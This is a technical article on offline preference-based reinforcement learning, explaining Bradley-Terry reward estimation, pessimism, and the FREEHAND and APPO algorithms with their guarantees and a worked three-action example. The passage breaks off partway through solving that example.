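# Limitations of offline preference-based policy learning and of its robust two-player formulations

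## Learning a policy from recorded comparisons

Offline preference-based policy learning is a branch of reinforcement learning, the field of machine learning in which a program learns to choose a series of actions that maximizes its total numerical reward. Here the program never sees the reward and must learn how to act from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour and human judgements about which of two recordings is better. Some methods with mathematical guarantees treat the problem as a two-player game. One player chooses the behaviour, and the other chooses the reward function, or rival way of behaving, that makes that choice look worst while still fitting the data.

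### The data and the reasons for working offline

In the standard setting, an episode lasts $H$ steps. At each step the learner observes a state and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and action. A policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory, $\tau$, is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode, and a segment is a shorter piece of a trajectory. For a robot arm that has to open a drawer, the states are joint positions, the actions are motor commands and a trajectory is one attempt. Every state-action pair has a reward. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, and the value of a policy is its average return.

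Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, assume two sets of data, both from a single behaviour policy $\mu$. The first contains pairs of trajectories, each with a label $y$ that is 1 if the judge prefers the second trajectory and 0 otherwise. The second contains unlabelled trajectories, which are easier to collect because nobody has to judge them, and which still provide information about how the environment changes from step to step and what $\mu$ tends to do. The aim is a policy whose value is within a small $\epsilon$ of the best possible. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow the two trajectories in a pair to come from different distributions. They also allow a reward that applies to the whole trajectory and doesn't split into steps, like a quality score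 for a finished text. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) still uses the simpler version, with independent pairs from $\mu$ and a binary label.

Most existing methods use the data in two stages, as Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, describe: they fit a reward model to the labelled pairs, then run an ordinary offline learning algorithm on the unlabelled data with that model supplying the rewards. (Their own method reverses the order and learns a representation of the unlabelled data before it touches the preferences.)

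The main reasons to learn offline are to avoid expense and harm. In clinical trials, recommendation systems and online teaching, the environment includes patients, users and students. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that such people are hard to simulate accurately, so a learner that experiments must experiment on them, and it makes its worst decisions early. Learning from logs of normal operation avoids this, and health records and recordings of human drivers already exist in quantity. Human preferences are also slow and expensive to collect, which Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, treat as a main barrier to preference-based learning.

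The drawback is that an offline learner cannot correct its mistakes by collecting new data. If an online learner overrates an action, it will try the action, get a poor result and lower its estimate. In offline learning, the error remains in the deployed policy.

### From judgements to a reward estimate

To turn labels into rewards, one needs an assumption about how judges choose. The usual one is that the probability of preferring $\tau^1$ to $\tau^0$ depends only on the difference between their true returns:

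$$P(\tau^1 \text{ preferred to } \tau^0) = \Phi\big(r^*(\tau^1) - r^*(\tau^0)\big)$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward function, and the link function $\Phi$ is increasing with values between 0 and 1. If $\Phi$ is the logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, this is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Two trajectories with equal returns are then each preferred half the time. If their returns differ by 0.3, the better one is preferred 57% of the time. This rises to 73% for a difference of 1 and more than 99% for a difference of 5.

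The link function flattens at its ends, so when one trajectory wins nearly every time, the labels hardly help distinguish a return difference of 8 from one of 10. Kang and Oh measure this problem with a constant $\kappa$, which is one over the smallest slope of the link function on the range of possible return differences. For the logistic function, $\kappa$ is about 5 when differences are at most 1 and about 22,000 when they can be as large as 10.

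Given the link function, the reward estimate $\hat r$ is the reward function, within some chosen class, that makes the recorded labels most probable. Equivalently, it minimises the average of

$$-\,y \log \Phi\big(r(\tau^1) - r(\tau^0)\big) - (1-y)\log \Phi\big(r(\tau^0) - r(\tau^1)\big)$$

over the labelled pairs. This is maximum likelihood estimation, and with a neural network for $r$ it is an ordinary classification problem.

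The formula depends only on differences in return, so adding 5 to the return of every trajectory leaves each predicted probability unchanged, and no number of labels can determine the overall level. Statisticians deal with this by imposing a constraint. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, require the reward parameters to sum to zero, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) covers a whole family of such constraints. The missing constant does not affect the choice of policy, because it shifts every policy's value equally, but it does affect how one expresses uncertainty. Zhan and colleagues note that preference data can bound the error in the difference between two trajectories' rewards but not in the reward of a single trajectory, so they always score a policy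 relative to some reference behaviour.

The maximum likelihood estimate may also not exist. Suppose an arrow runs from item $i$ to item $j$ whenever a judge has preferred $i$ to $j$ at least once. Ford showed in 1957 that the Bradley-Terry model has a unique finite estimate, once a constraint fixes the overall level of the rewards, exactly when a path of arrows leads from every item to every other. No arrow leads to an undefeated item, so the condition fails. The likelihood then keeps rising as that item's reward rises, and *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) gives plus infinity as the optimum. Butler's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes the same effect as fitted probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. If the rewards have an upper bound, the undefeated item's estimate goes to that bound, whether the item has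 won once or a thousand times.

### Three actions and a thousand pairs

A small example shows how this affects a policy. Each episode has one step, no states, and three possible actions, so an action is a whole trajectory. Rewards are known to lie between 0 and 1. The last column of the table gives the reward estimate after one unlucky draw of the labels.

| Action | True reward | Share of recordings | Estimate after an unlucky draw |
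|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.899 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.001 | 1 |

Of 1,000 random pairs from the recordings, about 808 compare A with A and another 10 compare B with B. These pairs provide no information about the rewards, because the difference is zero under every reward function. About 180 pairs compare A with B. If judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, B should win about 103 of those, which gives an estimated difference of $\ln(103/77) \approx 0.29$, close to the true 0.3. The remaining two or so pairs compare C with something else, nearly always A.

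C is worse than A by 0.3, so it wins a comparison with A about 43% of the time. If there are two such comparisons, C wins both with a probability of about 18%. When C is undefeated, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated difference between C and A grows, so the estimate for C goes to 1 and the estimate for A falls to 0, while the estimate for B is 0.29. An algorithm that maximises the estimated reward then picks C, the worst of the three actions, and gets a reward of 0.2 instead of the 0.8 it would have got from B.

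Records other than two straight wins can also produce this result. The number of comparisons that include C is random, and two wins and one loss also put C above B. When such cases are included, plain maximisation picks C in roughly a quarter of all data sets of this size. In about one in seven data sets, C is never compared with A or B, so every value between 0 and 1 for C fits the data equally well.

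With 100,000 pairs, there would be around 200 comparisons with C, and the error in this case would almost disappear. Adding more rare actions would make the problem worse. If there were twenty like C, each with an independent 18% chance of an unbeaten record, the chance that at least one of them ends up at the top would be about 98%.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analysed the mechanism for data that include the rewards themselves. The average of $N$ noisy observations has a variance proportional to $1/N$, so estimates for rarely recorded actions vary widely. The error averages out to zero for an action named in advance, but not for one that an algorithm selects because its estimate is highest, since the selection and the error then depend on the same data. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation and distinguish it from two other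 sources of loss: imperfect optimisation, and an intrinsic uncertainty about what the best policy would encounter, which no algorithm can remove.

For preference data, Zhu and colleagues proved that the failure can persist at every sample size. Their example has four actions with true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. All but one of the $n$ comparisons are between the first and second actions, and the last is between the second and third. The second action wins that single comparison with a probability above 0.26, and after such a win the reward estimate typically ranks one of the first two actions highest, at a loss of at least 1 compared with the fourth. The expected loss stays above 0.1 for any $n > 1$. The fourth action never appears in a comparison, but its reward is still recoverable. Rewards in this model are weighted sums of known features, and the features make the fourth action's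 lead over the third equal to the first action's lead over the second, which can be estimated accurately from the data. A more cautious method uses this, and its loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The example is artificial because the decisive comparison is made only once, however large $n$ becomes, but it shows that plain maximisation can fail on lopsided data even when the information needed for a good choice is there. Zhu and colleagues connect this failure to overoptimisation, the pattern in which true performance first improves and then declines as a policy is pushed further towards a learned reward.

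### Pessimism

The cautious method is pessimism: judge each policy by the least favourable reward function that is consistent with the data, and choose the policy that does best on that test. The reason it works fits in one line. Suppose the estimate $\hat r(a)$ for each action lies within a known margin $\Gamma(a)$ of the truth, and let $\hat a$ be the action with the highest value of $\hat r(a) - \Gamma(a)$. If $a^*$ is the truly best action, then

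$$r^*(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*) \;\ge\; r^*(a^*) - 2\,\Gamma(a^*)$$

The loss is at most twice the margin of the best action. This bound doesn't depend on the margins of the other actions, so poor knowledge of C doesn't weaken it. Jin and colleagues extend the argument to many steps, where the loss is at most twice the sum of the margins along the path the optimal policy would take. Online algorithms often add a similar margin to their estimates to encourage exploration. Offline algorithms subtract the margin instead, because they can't collect new data to follow up on exploration.

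When the data are preferences, the margins have to apply to differences in reward. Zhan and colleagues build a confidence set of all reward functions whose log-likelihood is within $\zeta$ of the maximum. They then look for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the reference behaviour across this set. Zhu and colleagues take a similar approach for linear rewards and suggest using whatever is most common in the data as the reference.

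In the example, the most common action is A. After C's two lucky wins, the true reward function has a log-likelihood about 1.1 below the maximum, so a slack of 1.1 just keeps it in the set. With that slack, C could be up to 0.3 worse than A, while B is at least 0.07 better, so the pessimistic choice is B. With a slack of 2.5, the worst case for B also drops below A, so the pessimistic choice is A. This loses 0.3 compared with B, half of what plain maximisation lost, and a smaller slack would have avoided the loss. But the slack has to be chosen without knowing the true rewards. Searching the confidence set is also intractable in general when the rewards are neural networks, so Kang and Oh replace the set with a game against a reward player.

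All of this depends on coverage, meaning how well the recorded data represent what a given policy would do. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, distinguishes data that cover every policy from data that cover only one. Covering every policy can require an impossibly large data set. In Go, for example, almost any position is reachable under some policy, and the data would have to represent them all. Pessimism only requires coverage of the policy one hopes to match. The thousand pairs cover "always choose B" tolerably well and "always choose C" hardly at all, which does no harm because C is a bad action. If the true rewards of B and C were swapped, the same recordings would be nearly useless for finding the best action, because a pessimistic method would still reject C.

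## The game between a policy and a reward

FREEHAND, an algorithm by Zhan and colleagues, applies the pessimistic rule from the three-action example to episodes of any length and to general classes of reward functions, including neural networks. Kang and Oh propose a game-based alternative, APPO (Adversarial Preference-based Policy Optimization), and prove a guarantee for it under similar assumptions.

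### FREEHAND and the worst case over a confidence set

Let $V_r^\pi$ be the value of policy $\pi$ when the reward function is $r$, and let

$$G(\pi, r) = V_r^\pi - V_r^\mu$$

be the lead of $\pi$ over the behaviour policy under the same rewards. In its simplest version, FREEHAND takes the labelled pairs, a slack $\zeta$ and the true dynamics of the environment. It forms the confidence set $\hat{\mathcal R}$ around the reward estimate $\hat r$ and returns the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises $\min_{r \in \hat{\mathcal R}} G(\pi, r)$.

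The slack is a constant times $\log(\mathcal N/\delta)$, where $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. This slack is just large enough for the set to contain the true reward $r^*$ with high probability.

The method subtracts $V_r^\mu$ because preference labels do not determine the overall level of the returns. Without the subtraction, the worst case would depend on how far the reward class allows all returns to be lowered together. Zhan and colleagues allow any known reference distribution but recommend the one that produced one side of the labelled pairs, which here is $\mu$.

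The proof is short. Let $\pi_{\text{tar}}$ be any policy one hopes to match. If $r^*$ is in the confidence set, then

$$G(\pi_{\text{tar}}, r^*) - G(\hat\pi, r^*) \;\le\; G(\pi_{\text{tar}}, r^*) - \min_{r} G(\hat\pi, r) \;\le\; G(\pi_{\text{tar}}, r^*) - \min_{r} G(\pi_{\text{tar}}, r)$$

The first inequality holds because the true reward is no worse than the worst case, and the second because $\hat\pi$ has the best worst case of all policies. What remains is the error of a single reward function in the set, evaluated on the target policy. Every function in the set predicts return differences on the recorded pairs accurately, so the error on the target policy is small if the recordings cover that policy. With $M$ labelled pairs, the result is

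$$V_{r^*}^{\pi_{\text{tar}}} - V_{r^*}^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; c\, C_r\, \kappa \sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{M}}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The coverage term $C_r$ is the largest ratio, over the reward class, between the average error on the target policy and the root-mean-square error on the recorded pairs. It is never more than $\sqrt{C_{TR}}$, where the trajectory coverage constant $C_{TR}$ is the largest ratio of a trajectory's probability under the target policy to its probability under $\mu$. When the target is the reference policy itself, $C_r$ is zero, so FREEHAND does at least as well as the behaviour policy with high probability.

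Finding $\hat\pi$ is difficult. If the reward model is a neural network, the confidence set is an irregular region in weight space, and finding the worst reward function in it is a constrained non-convex problem. An exact method would have to solve this problem for every candidate policy. There are also many candidates, because FREEHAND allows rewards that depend on the whole trajectory, and the best policy may then depend on the full history so far. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are more than $10^{15}$ possible histories by the tenth step. If the dynamics are unknown, the algorithm also builds a confidence set of transition models and takes the worst case over both sets, which adds a third level of optimisation.

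Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the planning step is computationally hard in general. As a practical substitute, they replace the constraint with a negative log-likelihood term in the objective, weighted by a multiplier, and alternate gradient steps on the policy and the reward. Their theorem covers only the constrained problem.

### The earlier game for data with observed rewards

Ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the recordings include the rewards, already had a game with a penalty instead of a confidence set. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an algorithm called ATAC, in which a policy plays against a value function. A value function $f(s,a)$ estimates the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The game is a Stackelberg game, which means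 that a leader moves first and knows that a follower will respond to the move. Here the leader chooses a policy $\pi$. The follower chooses the value function that minimises

$$\mathbb E_\mu\big[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\big] + \beta\,\mathcal E_\mu(\pi, f)$$

where $f(s,\pi)$ is the average of $f$ over the actions that $\pi$ would take in $s$. The first term estimates the lead of $\pi$ over the behaviour policy, up to a constant factor. The second is the average squared inconsistency between $f$ and the recorded rewards and transitions, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The leader wants the policy whose estimated lead is largest after the follower's response.

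Cheng and colleagues call this relative pessimism, because the follower makes the policy look bad compared with $\mu$ rather than in absolute terms. They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy for every $\beta \ge 0$, given unlimited data and a value class that contains the true value functions. The true value function of $\pi$ has no inconsistency, so the follower never gives $\pi$ a larger lead than its true one. The leader can choose $\mu$, whose lead is always zero, so the policy it chooses has an estimated lead of at least zero and a true lead at least as large. In one of their benchmark tasks, ATAC beat the behaviour policy for $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10, while a version with absolute pessimism did so only in a narrow range.

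Like ATAC, FREEHAND subtracts the value of a reference policy, but Zhan and colleagues call the similarity superficial. ATAC subtracts it for safety when $\beta$ is badly chosen, whereas FREEHAND subtracts it because preference labels don't determine the level of the rewards.

### The penalty on pairs of trajectories

APPO uses the same kind of game for preference data. The policy player leads and the reward player follows:

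$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_\pi\, G(\pi, r^\pi), \qquad r^\pi \in \arg\min_r\, \big\{ G(\pi, r) + \lambda\,\mathcal E(r) \big\}$$

The reward player tries to make $\pi$ look worse than the behaviour policy, but pays a deviation penalty $\mathcal E(r)$, multiplied by the penalty weight $\lambda$, for departing from the reward estimate. Kang and Oh define the penalty as

$$\mathcal E(r) = \mathbb E_{\tau^0, \tau^1 \sim \mu} \Big|\big[r(\tau^0) - r(\tau^1)\big] - \big[\hat r(\tau^0) - \hat r(\tau^1)\big]\Big|$$

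To compute the penalty, one takes two recorded trajectories, finds the difference between their returns under $r$ and under the reward estimate $\hat r$, and averages the absolute gap between these two differences over many pairs. Adding the same constant to all returns does not change the penalty. The pairs need no labels, because the penalty compares $r$ with $\hat r$, not with a judge's decisions. The labelled data affect the game only through $\hat r$.

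A more obvious penalty would be the loss in likelihood, which is how much worse $r$ fits the labels than $\hat r$ does. Kang and Oh reject it because the penalised form of the confidence-set problem has a multiplier on the likelihood term, which the game would have to omit. The three-action example shows the effect. The true rewards of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, and $\mu$ chooses them with probabilities 0.899, 0.1 and 0.001. Suppose labels are unlimited, so the reward estimate is exactly right, and consider the policy "always B".

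If the reward player lowers the reward of B by a small amount $\Delta$, this policy's lead over $\mu$ falls by $0.9\Delta$. The average likelihood loss rises by only about $0.022\Delta^2$, since the likelihood is flat near its maximum and few pairs include B. With a multiplier of 1, the reward player sets the reward to 1 for A and 0 for B, which reduces the lead by 1.17 and raises the loss by about 0.04. The policy player's best response is to stay close to the recordings. It picks B about 11% of the time and earns an average of 0.53, although the labels are enough to show that B is worth 0.8.

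A larger multiplier would help in this example, but no fixed value is enough for every problem. The reward player's gain is proportional to $\Delta$ and the penalty to $\Delta^2$, so a small enough departure from the correct estimate always gives the reward player a net gain. If the penalty uses the absolute difference instead, both are proportional to $\Delta$. Lowering B by $\Delta$ then gains $0.9\Delta$ and adds a penalty of $0.18\lambda\Delta$, so for $\lambda$ above 5 the reward player does best by keeping the correct estimate. The theorem requires $\lambda > C_{TR}$, which is 10 here.

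ATAC's safety property only partly carries over to APPO. In ATAC the penalty is zero at the true value function, but in APPO the penalty at the true reward is $\lambda\,\mathcal E(r^*)$, which is positive whenever the reward estimate is wrong on recorded pairs. The same argument therefore shows only that the exact solution of the game is at most $\lambda\,\mathcal E(r^*)$ worse than the behaviour policy.

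### From rewards to value functions

To solve the game, one can alternate between the players: find the worst reward for the current policy, improve the policy against that reward, and repeat. Kang and Oh first analyse a version that does exactly this, called APPO-rollout. In each round it runs the current policy in the environment to measure its value, so it is not an offline algorithm. It serves as a stepping stone to the main algorithm, which relies on an identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002, known as the performance difference lemma:

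$$G(\pi, r) = \sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb E_{(s,a) \sim \mu \text{ at step } h}\big[Q_h(s,\pi) - Q_h(s,a)\big]$$

Here $Q_h(s,a)$ is the expected reward from step $h$ onwards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$, and $Q_h(s,\pi)$ is its average over the actions of $\pi$. The identity follows from comparing hybrid policies that follow $\mu$ for some number of steps and then switch to $\pi$. Moving the switch from just before step $h$ to just after it changes only which policy the action at step $h$ comes from. The state at that step still comes from $\mu$ and all later actions still come from $\pi$, so the value falls by the average of $Q_h(s,\pi) - Q_h(s,a)$, with $s$ and $a$ drawn from $\mu$. Adding up these changes over all $H$ steps gives the value of $\pi$ minus the value of $\mu$.

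The right-hand side only needs states and actions that $\mu$ visited, and those are in the recordings. It also needs the function $Q$, which depends on the reward function and the dynamics. Kang and Oh therefore let the reward player choose a value function $f$ directly and work out the reward it implies:

$$r_h(s,a) = f_h(s,a) - \mathbb E_{s'}\big[f_{h+1}(s', \pi)\big]$$

with $f_{H+1} = 0$. If $f$ gives an action a value of 0.7, and the average value of the next state is 0.5, the action itself must have a reward of 0.2. This is the Bellman equation, which links the value at one step to the value at the next, solved for the reward. The implied reward depends on the current policy, because $f_{h+1}(s',\pi)$ does. If $f$ is the policy's value function under the true rewards, the implied reward is the true reward.

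Averaging over next states requires the dynamics, so the algorithm uses a transition model $\hat P$ learned from the recordings. With this change of variable, the reward player's whole problem involves only recorded data. The policy player can also use the value function directly to determine which actions to favour, so the algorithm no longer needs to evaluate the policy separately.

### The algorithm step by step

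The full algorithm is as follows:

1. Start with the policy $\pi^1$ that gives all actions equal probability in every state. Fix the penalty weight $\lambda$, the step size $\eta$ and the number of rounds $T$.
2. Fit the reward estimate $\hat r$ to the labelled pairs and the transition model $\hat P$ to the unlabelled trajectories, both by maximum likelihood.
3. In each round $t$, make the reward player's move by finding the value function $f^t$ that minimises
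$$\sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[f_h(s_h, \pi^t) - f_h(s_h, a_h)\big] + \lambda\,\hat{\mathcal E}(f)$$
where $\hat{\mathcal E}(f)$ is the average deviation penalty of the implied reward on the unlabelled pairs.
4. In the same round, make the policy player's move by setting $\pi^{t+1}(a \mid s)$ proportional to $\pi^t(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta f^t(s,a)}$ at each step.
5. After $T$ rounds, return the uniform mixture of $\pi^1, \dots, \pi^T$. At the start of each episode, the mixture picks one of these policies at random and follows it to the end.

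The first term in step 3 rewards the follower for assigning low values to the current policy's actions and high values to the recorded ones. The penalty limits this by keeping the implied return differences close to those of $\hat r$.

Step 4 gradually shifts probability towards actions with high values. The theorem sets $\eta = \sqrt{2\log|\mathcal A| / (R^2 T)}$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $R$ is the largest possible return. With three actions, returns up to 1 and 1,000 rounds, $\eta$ is about 0.047. If one action's value is 0.3 higher than another's, the odds of choosing it over the other rise by about 1.4% in a round, and more than a millionfold if the gap lasts all 1,000 rounds. The shift is gradual because the reward player changes its answer every round, and a policy that jumped to the best action each time could swing back and forth.

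Steps 3 and 4 are ordinary tasks for neural networks, though step 3 is non-convex. Kang and Oh built and tested a neural version, which differs from these steps in several ways.

### The guarantee

Let $M$ be the number of labelled pairs and $N$ the number of unlabelled pairs of trajectories. Write $\mathcal R$, $\mathcal P$ and $\mathcal F$ for the classes of reward functions, transition models and value functions, and $|\cdot|$ for the size of a class. Kang and Oh prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss of the returned policy compared with the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is at most a constant times

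$$C_{TR}\,\kappa\sqrt{\frac{H L_R}{M}} \;+\; RH\sqrt{\frac{\max\{HT L_F,\ L_P\}}{N}} \;+\; RH\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{T}}$$

The class sizes enter only through logarithms: $L_R = \log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)$ for rewards, $L_F = \log(H|\mathcal F|/\delta)$ for value functions and $L_P = \log(H|\mathcal P|/\delta)$ for transition models. For infinite classes such as neural networks, covering numbers (the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class to a given accuracy) replace the sizes. To bring the loss down to $\epsilon$, the theorem requires, up to logarithmic factors,

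$$M \propto \frac{C_{TR}^2\,\kappa^2 H}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad N \propto \frac{R^4 H^5}{\epsilon^4}, \qquad T \propto \frac{R^2 H^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

The count for $N$ also has a term proportional to $R^2H^2/\epsilon^2$ for learning the dynamics, but this term matters less as $\epsilon$ shrinks. The constants are unspecified, so the formulas show how the requirements grow but not how many trajectories a given task needs. The table gives each requirement as a multiple of its value at the original target.

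| Target loss | Labelled pairs | Unlabelled trajectories | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\epsilon/2$ | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| $\epsilon/4$ | 16 | 256 | 16 |

Longer episodes also require more data. If $H$ doubles and everything else stays fixed, the theorem requires twice as many labels and 32 times as many unlabelled trajectories. If the largest return doubles as well, it requires 512 times as many unlabelled trajectories. In practice, $C_{TR}$ and $\kappa$ also tend to grow with episode length.

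### The proof as an argument

The proof splits the loss in round $t$ into three parts. Let $r^t$ be the reward that $f^t$ implies under the true dynamics. Then

$$V_{r^*}^{\pi^*} - V_{r^*}^{\pi^t} = \underbrace{G(\pi^*, r^*) - G(\pi^*, \hat r)}_{\text{error of the reward estimate}} + \underbrace{G(\pi^*, \hat r) - G(\pi^*, r^t) + G(\pi^t, r^t) - G(\pi^t, r^*)}_{\text{optimisation error}} + \underbrace{G(\pi^*, r^t) - G(\pi^t, r^t)}_{\text{policy regret}}$$

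The equation is an identity, since the intermediate terms cancel. The work is in bounding each part.

**Error of the reward estimate.** This is the amount by which $\hat r$ misjudges the optimal policy's lead over $\mu$. Maximum likelihood makes the predicted label probabilities accurate on recorded pairs, provided that the true reward is in the class and judges follow the assumed link function. Dividing by the slope of the link function turns errors in probability into errors in return differences, which introduces $\kappa$. The root-mean-square error on recorded pairs is then at most

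$$\epsilon_r = \kappa\sqrt{\frac{c\,H\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{M}}$$

with $c$ again a constant. The optimal policy produces different trajectories, but none of them is more than $C_{TR}$ times as likely as under $\mu$. The mean squared error can therefore grow by a factor of at most $C_{TR}$, and this part of the loss is at most $\sqrt{C_{TR}}\,\epsilon_r$.

**Optimisation error.** Here the game replaces the confidence set. Coverage and the condition on the penalty weight give

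$$G(\pi^*, \hat r) - G(\pi^*, r^t) \;\le\; C_{TR}\,\mathcal E(r^t) \;\le\; \lambda\,\mathcal E(r^t)$$

so the penalty that the reward player paid is at least as large as the disagreement between $\hat r$ and $r^t$ about the optimal policy. The reward player could also have chosen the value function of $\pi^t$ under the true reward, as long as the value class contains it. Since $f^t$ minimises the objective on the data,

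$$G(\pi^t, r^t) + \lambda\,\mathcal E(r^t) \;\le\; G(\pi^t, r^*) + \lambda\,\mathcal E(r^*) + 2\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ bounds the gap between the objective on the data and the same objective with unlimited data and the true dynamics. Together, the two inequalities limit the optimisation error to $\lambda\,\mathcal E(r^*) + 2\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$. The penalty of the true reward is at most $\epsilon_r$, because an average absolute error can't exceed a root-mean-square error.

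This argument holds only if the minimisation is exact in every round and the transition class contains the true dynamics, so that $\hat P$ converges to them. It uses the value class only for the true reward and the policies the algorithm produces, although Kang and Oh assume that the class contains the value functions of all policies under all rewards in $\mathcal R$.

The last part, the policy regret, compares $\pi^t$ with the optimal policy under the reward player's choice $r^t$. Averaged over the rounds, it shrinks like $RH\sqrt{\log|\mathcal A|/T}$ for any sequence of bounded value functions, including adversarial ones. This is a standard result for the exponential update, which raises the probability of actions with consistently high values fast enough that the average shortfall vanishes. It doesn't require coverage or correct labels, but it requires many rounds. With ten steps, four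 actions and returns up to 1, it takes at least about 7,000 rounds to bring this term in the bound below 0.1.

Averaging over the rounds gives a total loss of at most $(\sqrt{C_{TR}} + \lambda)\,\epsilon_r + 2\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ plus the regret. When $\lambda$ is proportional to $C_{TR}$, the first term becomes the $C_{TR}\,\epsilon_r$ term in the theorem.

The fourth power of $\epsilon$ in the unlabelled count comes from $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$. The policy in each round depends on earlier value functions that the algorithm fitted to the same recordings, so the recordings are not a fresh sample for evaluating that policy. The proof therefore has to cover every policy that could have arisen, up to $|\mathcal F|^T$ at each step. The logarithm of this number is proportional to $T$, so the sampling error is proportional to $\sqrt{T/N}$. Since $T$ grows like $1/\epsilon^2$, $N$ must grow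 like $1/\epsilon^4$. APPO-rollout needs only order $1/\epsilon^2$ recordings, but it collects new trajectories in every round, and these total order $1/\epsilon^4$.

The published proof appears to omit a factor of $\lambda$. The objective multiplies the penalty by $\lambda$, so the penalty's sampling error should be multiplied by $\lambda$ too, but the last step of the bound on $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ adds it without the weight. Restoring the weight multiplies the second term of the guarantee by up to $C_{TR}$, and the number of unlabelled trajectories needed by up to $C_{TR}^2$. The dependence on $\epsilon$ doesn't change, but poor coverage would then increase the amount of unlabelled data needed as well as the number of labels.

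The proof also shows that APPO's guarantee requires more labels than FREEHAND's. Kang and Oh write that the two labelled counts match, but this is true only of their dependence on $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$. FREEHAND's count is proportional to $C_r^2$, which is at most $C_{TR}$, while APPO's is proportional to $C_{TR}^2$. If $C_{TR}$ is 100, this alone increases the number of labels by a factor of at least 100. The extra factor arises because the penalty also applies to the true reward, with a weight of at least $C_{TR}$. Kang and Oh acknowledge that APPO also needs more unlabelled data than the version of FREEHAND for unknown dynamics, which needs a number proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. APPO's advantage is that it replaces a nested search over confidence sets with two optimisation problems per round that can at least be attempted with standard software. To their knowledge in 2025, it was the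 first offline preference-based algorithm with both a bound on the data it needs and a practical implementation.

### The premises

Kang and Oh number four of their premises as assumptions: those on rewards, dynamics, value functions and coverage. The others are in the problem set-up, the conditions of the theorem or the steps of the algorithm. In full, the guarantee assumes the following:

1. **Environment.** Episodes have a fixed length $H$ and the number of actions is finite. The next state and the reward depend only on the current step, state and action, and the return is the sum of the rewards.
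2. **Data.** All labelled and unlabelled pairs are independent samples from a single behaviour policy $\mu$.
3. **Labels.** The probability of preferring one trajectory to another depends only on the difference between their true returns, through a known increasing link function with finite $\kappa$.
4. **Reward class.** The class $\mathcal R$ contains the true reward function at every step, and every reward function in the search gives returns between 0 and $R$.
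5. **Transition class.** The class $\mathcal P$ contains the true dynamics at every step.
6. **Value class.** The class $\mathcal F$ contains the value function of every policy under every reward function in the search, and all its members lie between 0 and $R$.
7. **Coverage.** No trajectory is more than $C_{TR}$ times as likely under the optimal policy as under $\mu$, for some finite $C_{TR}$.
8. **Penalty weight.** The user sets $\lambda$ above $C_{TR}$ but within a constant factor of it.
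9. **Optimisation.** The algorithm finds the exact maximum-likelihood estimates and the exact minimiser $f^t$ in every round, applies the exponential update exactly with the prescribed step size, and returns the mixture of all $T$ policies.

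## What the user must fix in advance: the penalty weight and the function classes

Before running APPO, the user must choose the penalty weight $\lambda$ and three function classes, for rewards, transitions and values. The guarantee assumes that these choices suit the problem, but the user doesn't yet know its solution.

### The weight and the constant behind it

The theorem sets $\lambda$ above $C_{TR}$ but within a constant factor of it. For a single trajectory, the ratio behind $C_{TR}$ is the product of $\pi^*(a \mid s)/\mu(a \mid s)$ over all steps, because the environment's transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel. One can estimate $\mu$ from the recordings, but $\pi^*$ is the policy the algorithm is supposed to find. Jiang and Xie note a similar problem with coverage of single states and actions, where the constant is generally inaccessible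 because it depends on the environment's dynamics.

A rough guess doesn't help much in long episodes. Suppose the optimal policy is deterministic, and $\mu$ takes the optimal action with probability 0.5 at each of 20 steps. Then $C_{TR}$ is about 1,050,000. If the probability is 0.6, $C_{TR}$ is about 27,000. A user who mistakes 0.5 for 0.6 when judging the recorded behaviour is therefore wrong about $\lambda$ by a factor of about 38.

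If the penalty weight $\lambda$ is too low, the reward player can gain by contradicting correct estimates. A weight that is too high loosens the bound on the loss, which includes $\lambda$ times the error of the reward estimate. A weight ten times too large multiplies the number of labels the theorem requires by up to 100.

### Solving the three-action game

The three-action example of the game is small enough to solve by hand, though Kang and Oh don't work through one. The behaviour policy picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.899, 0.1 and 0.001, and after the unlucky draw the actions' estimates are 0, 0.29 and 1.

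Let $d(a) = r(a) - \hat r(a)$ be the reward player's departure from the estimate for action $a$. Up to a constant, the reward player minimises

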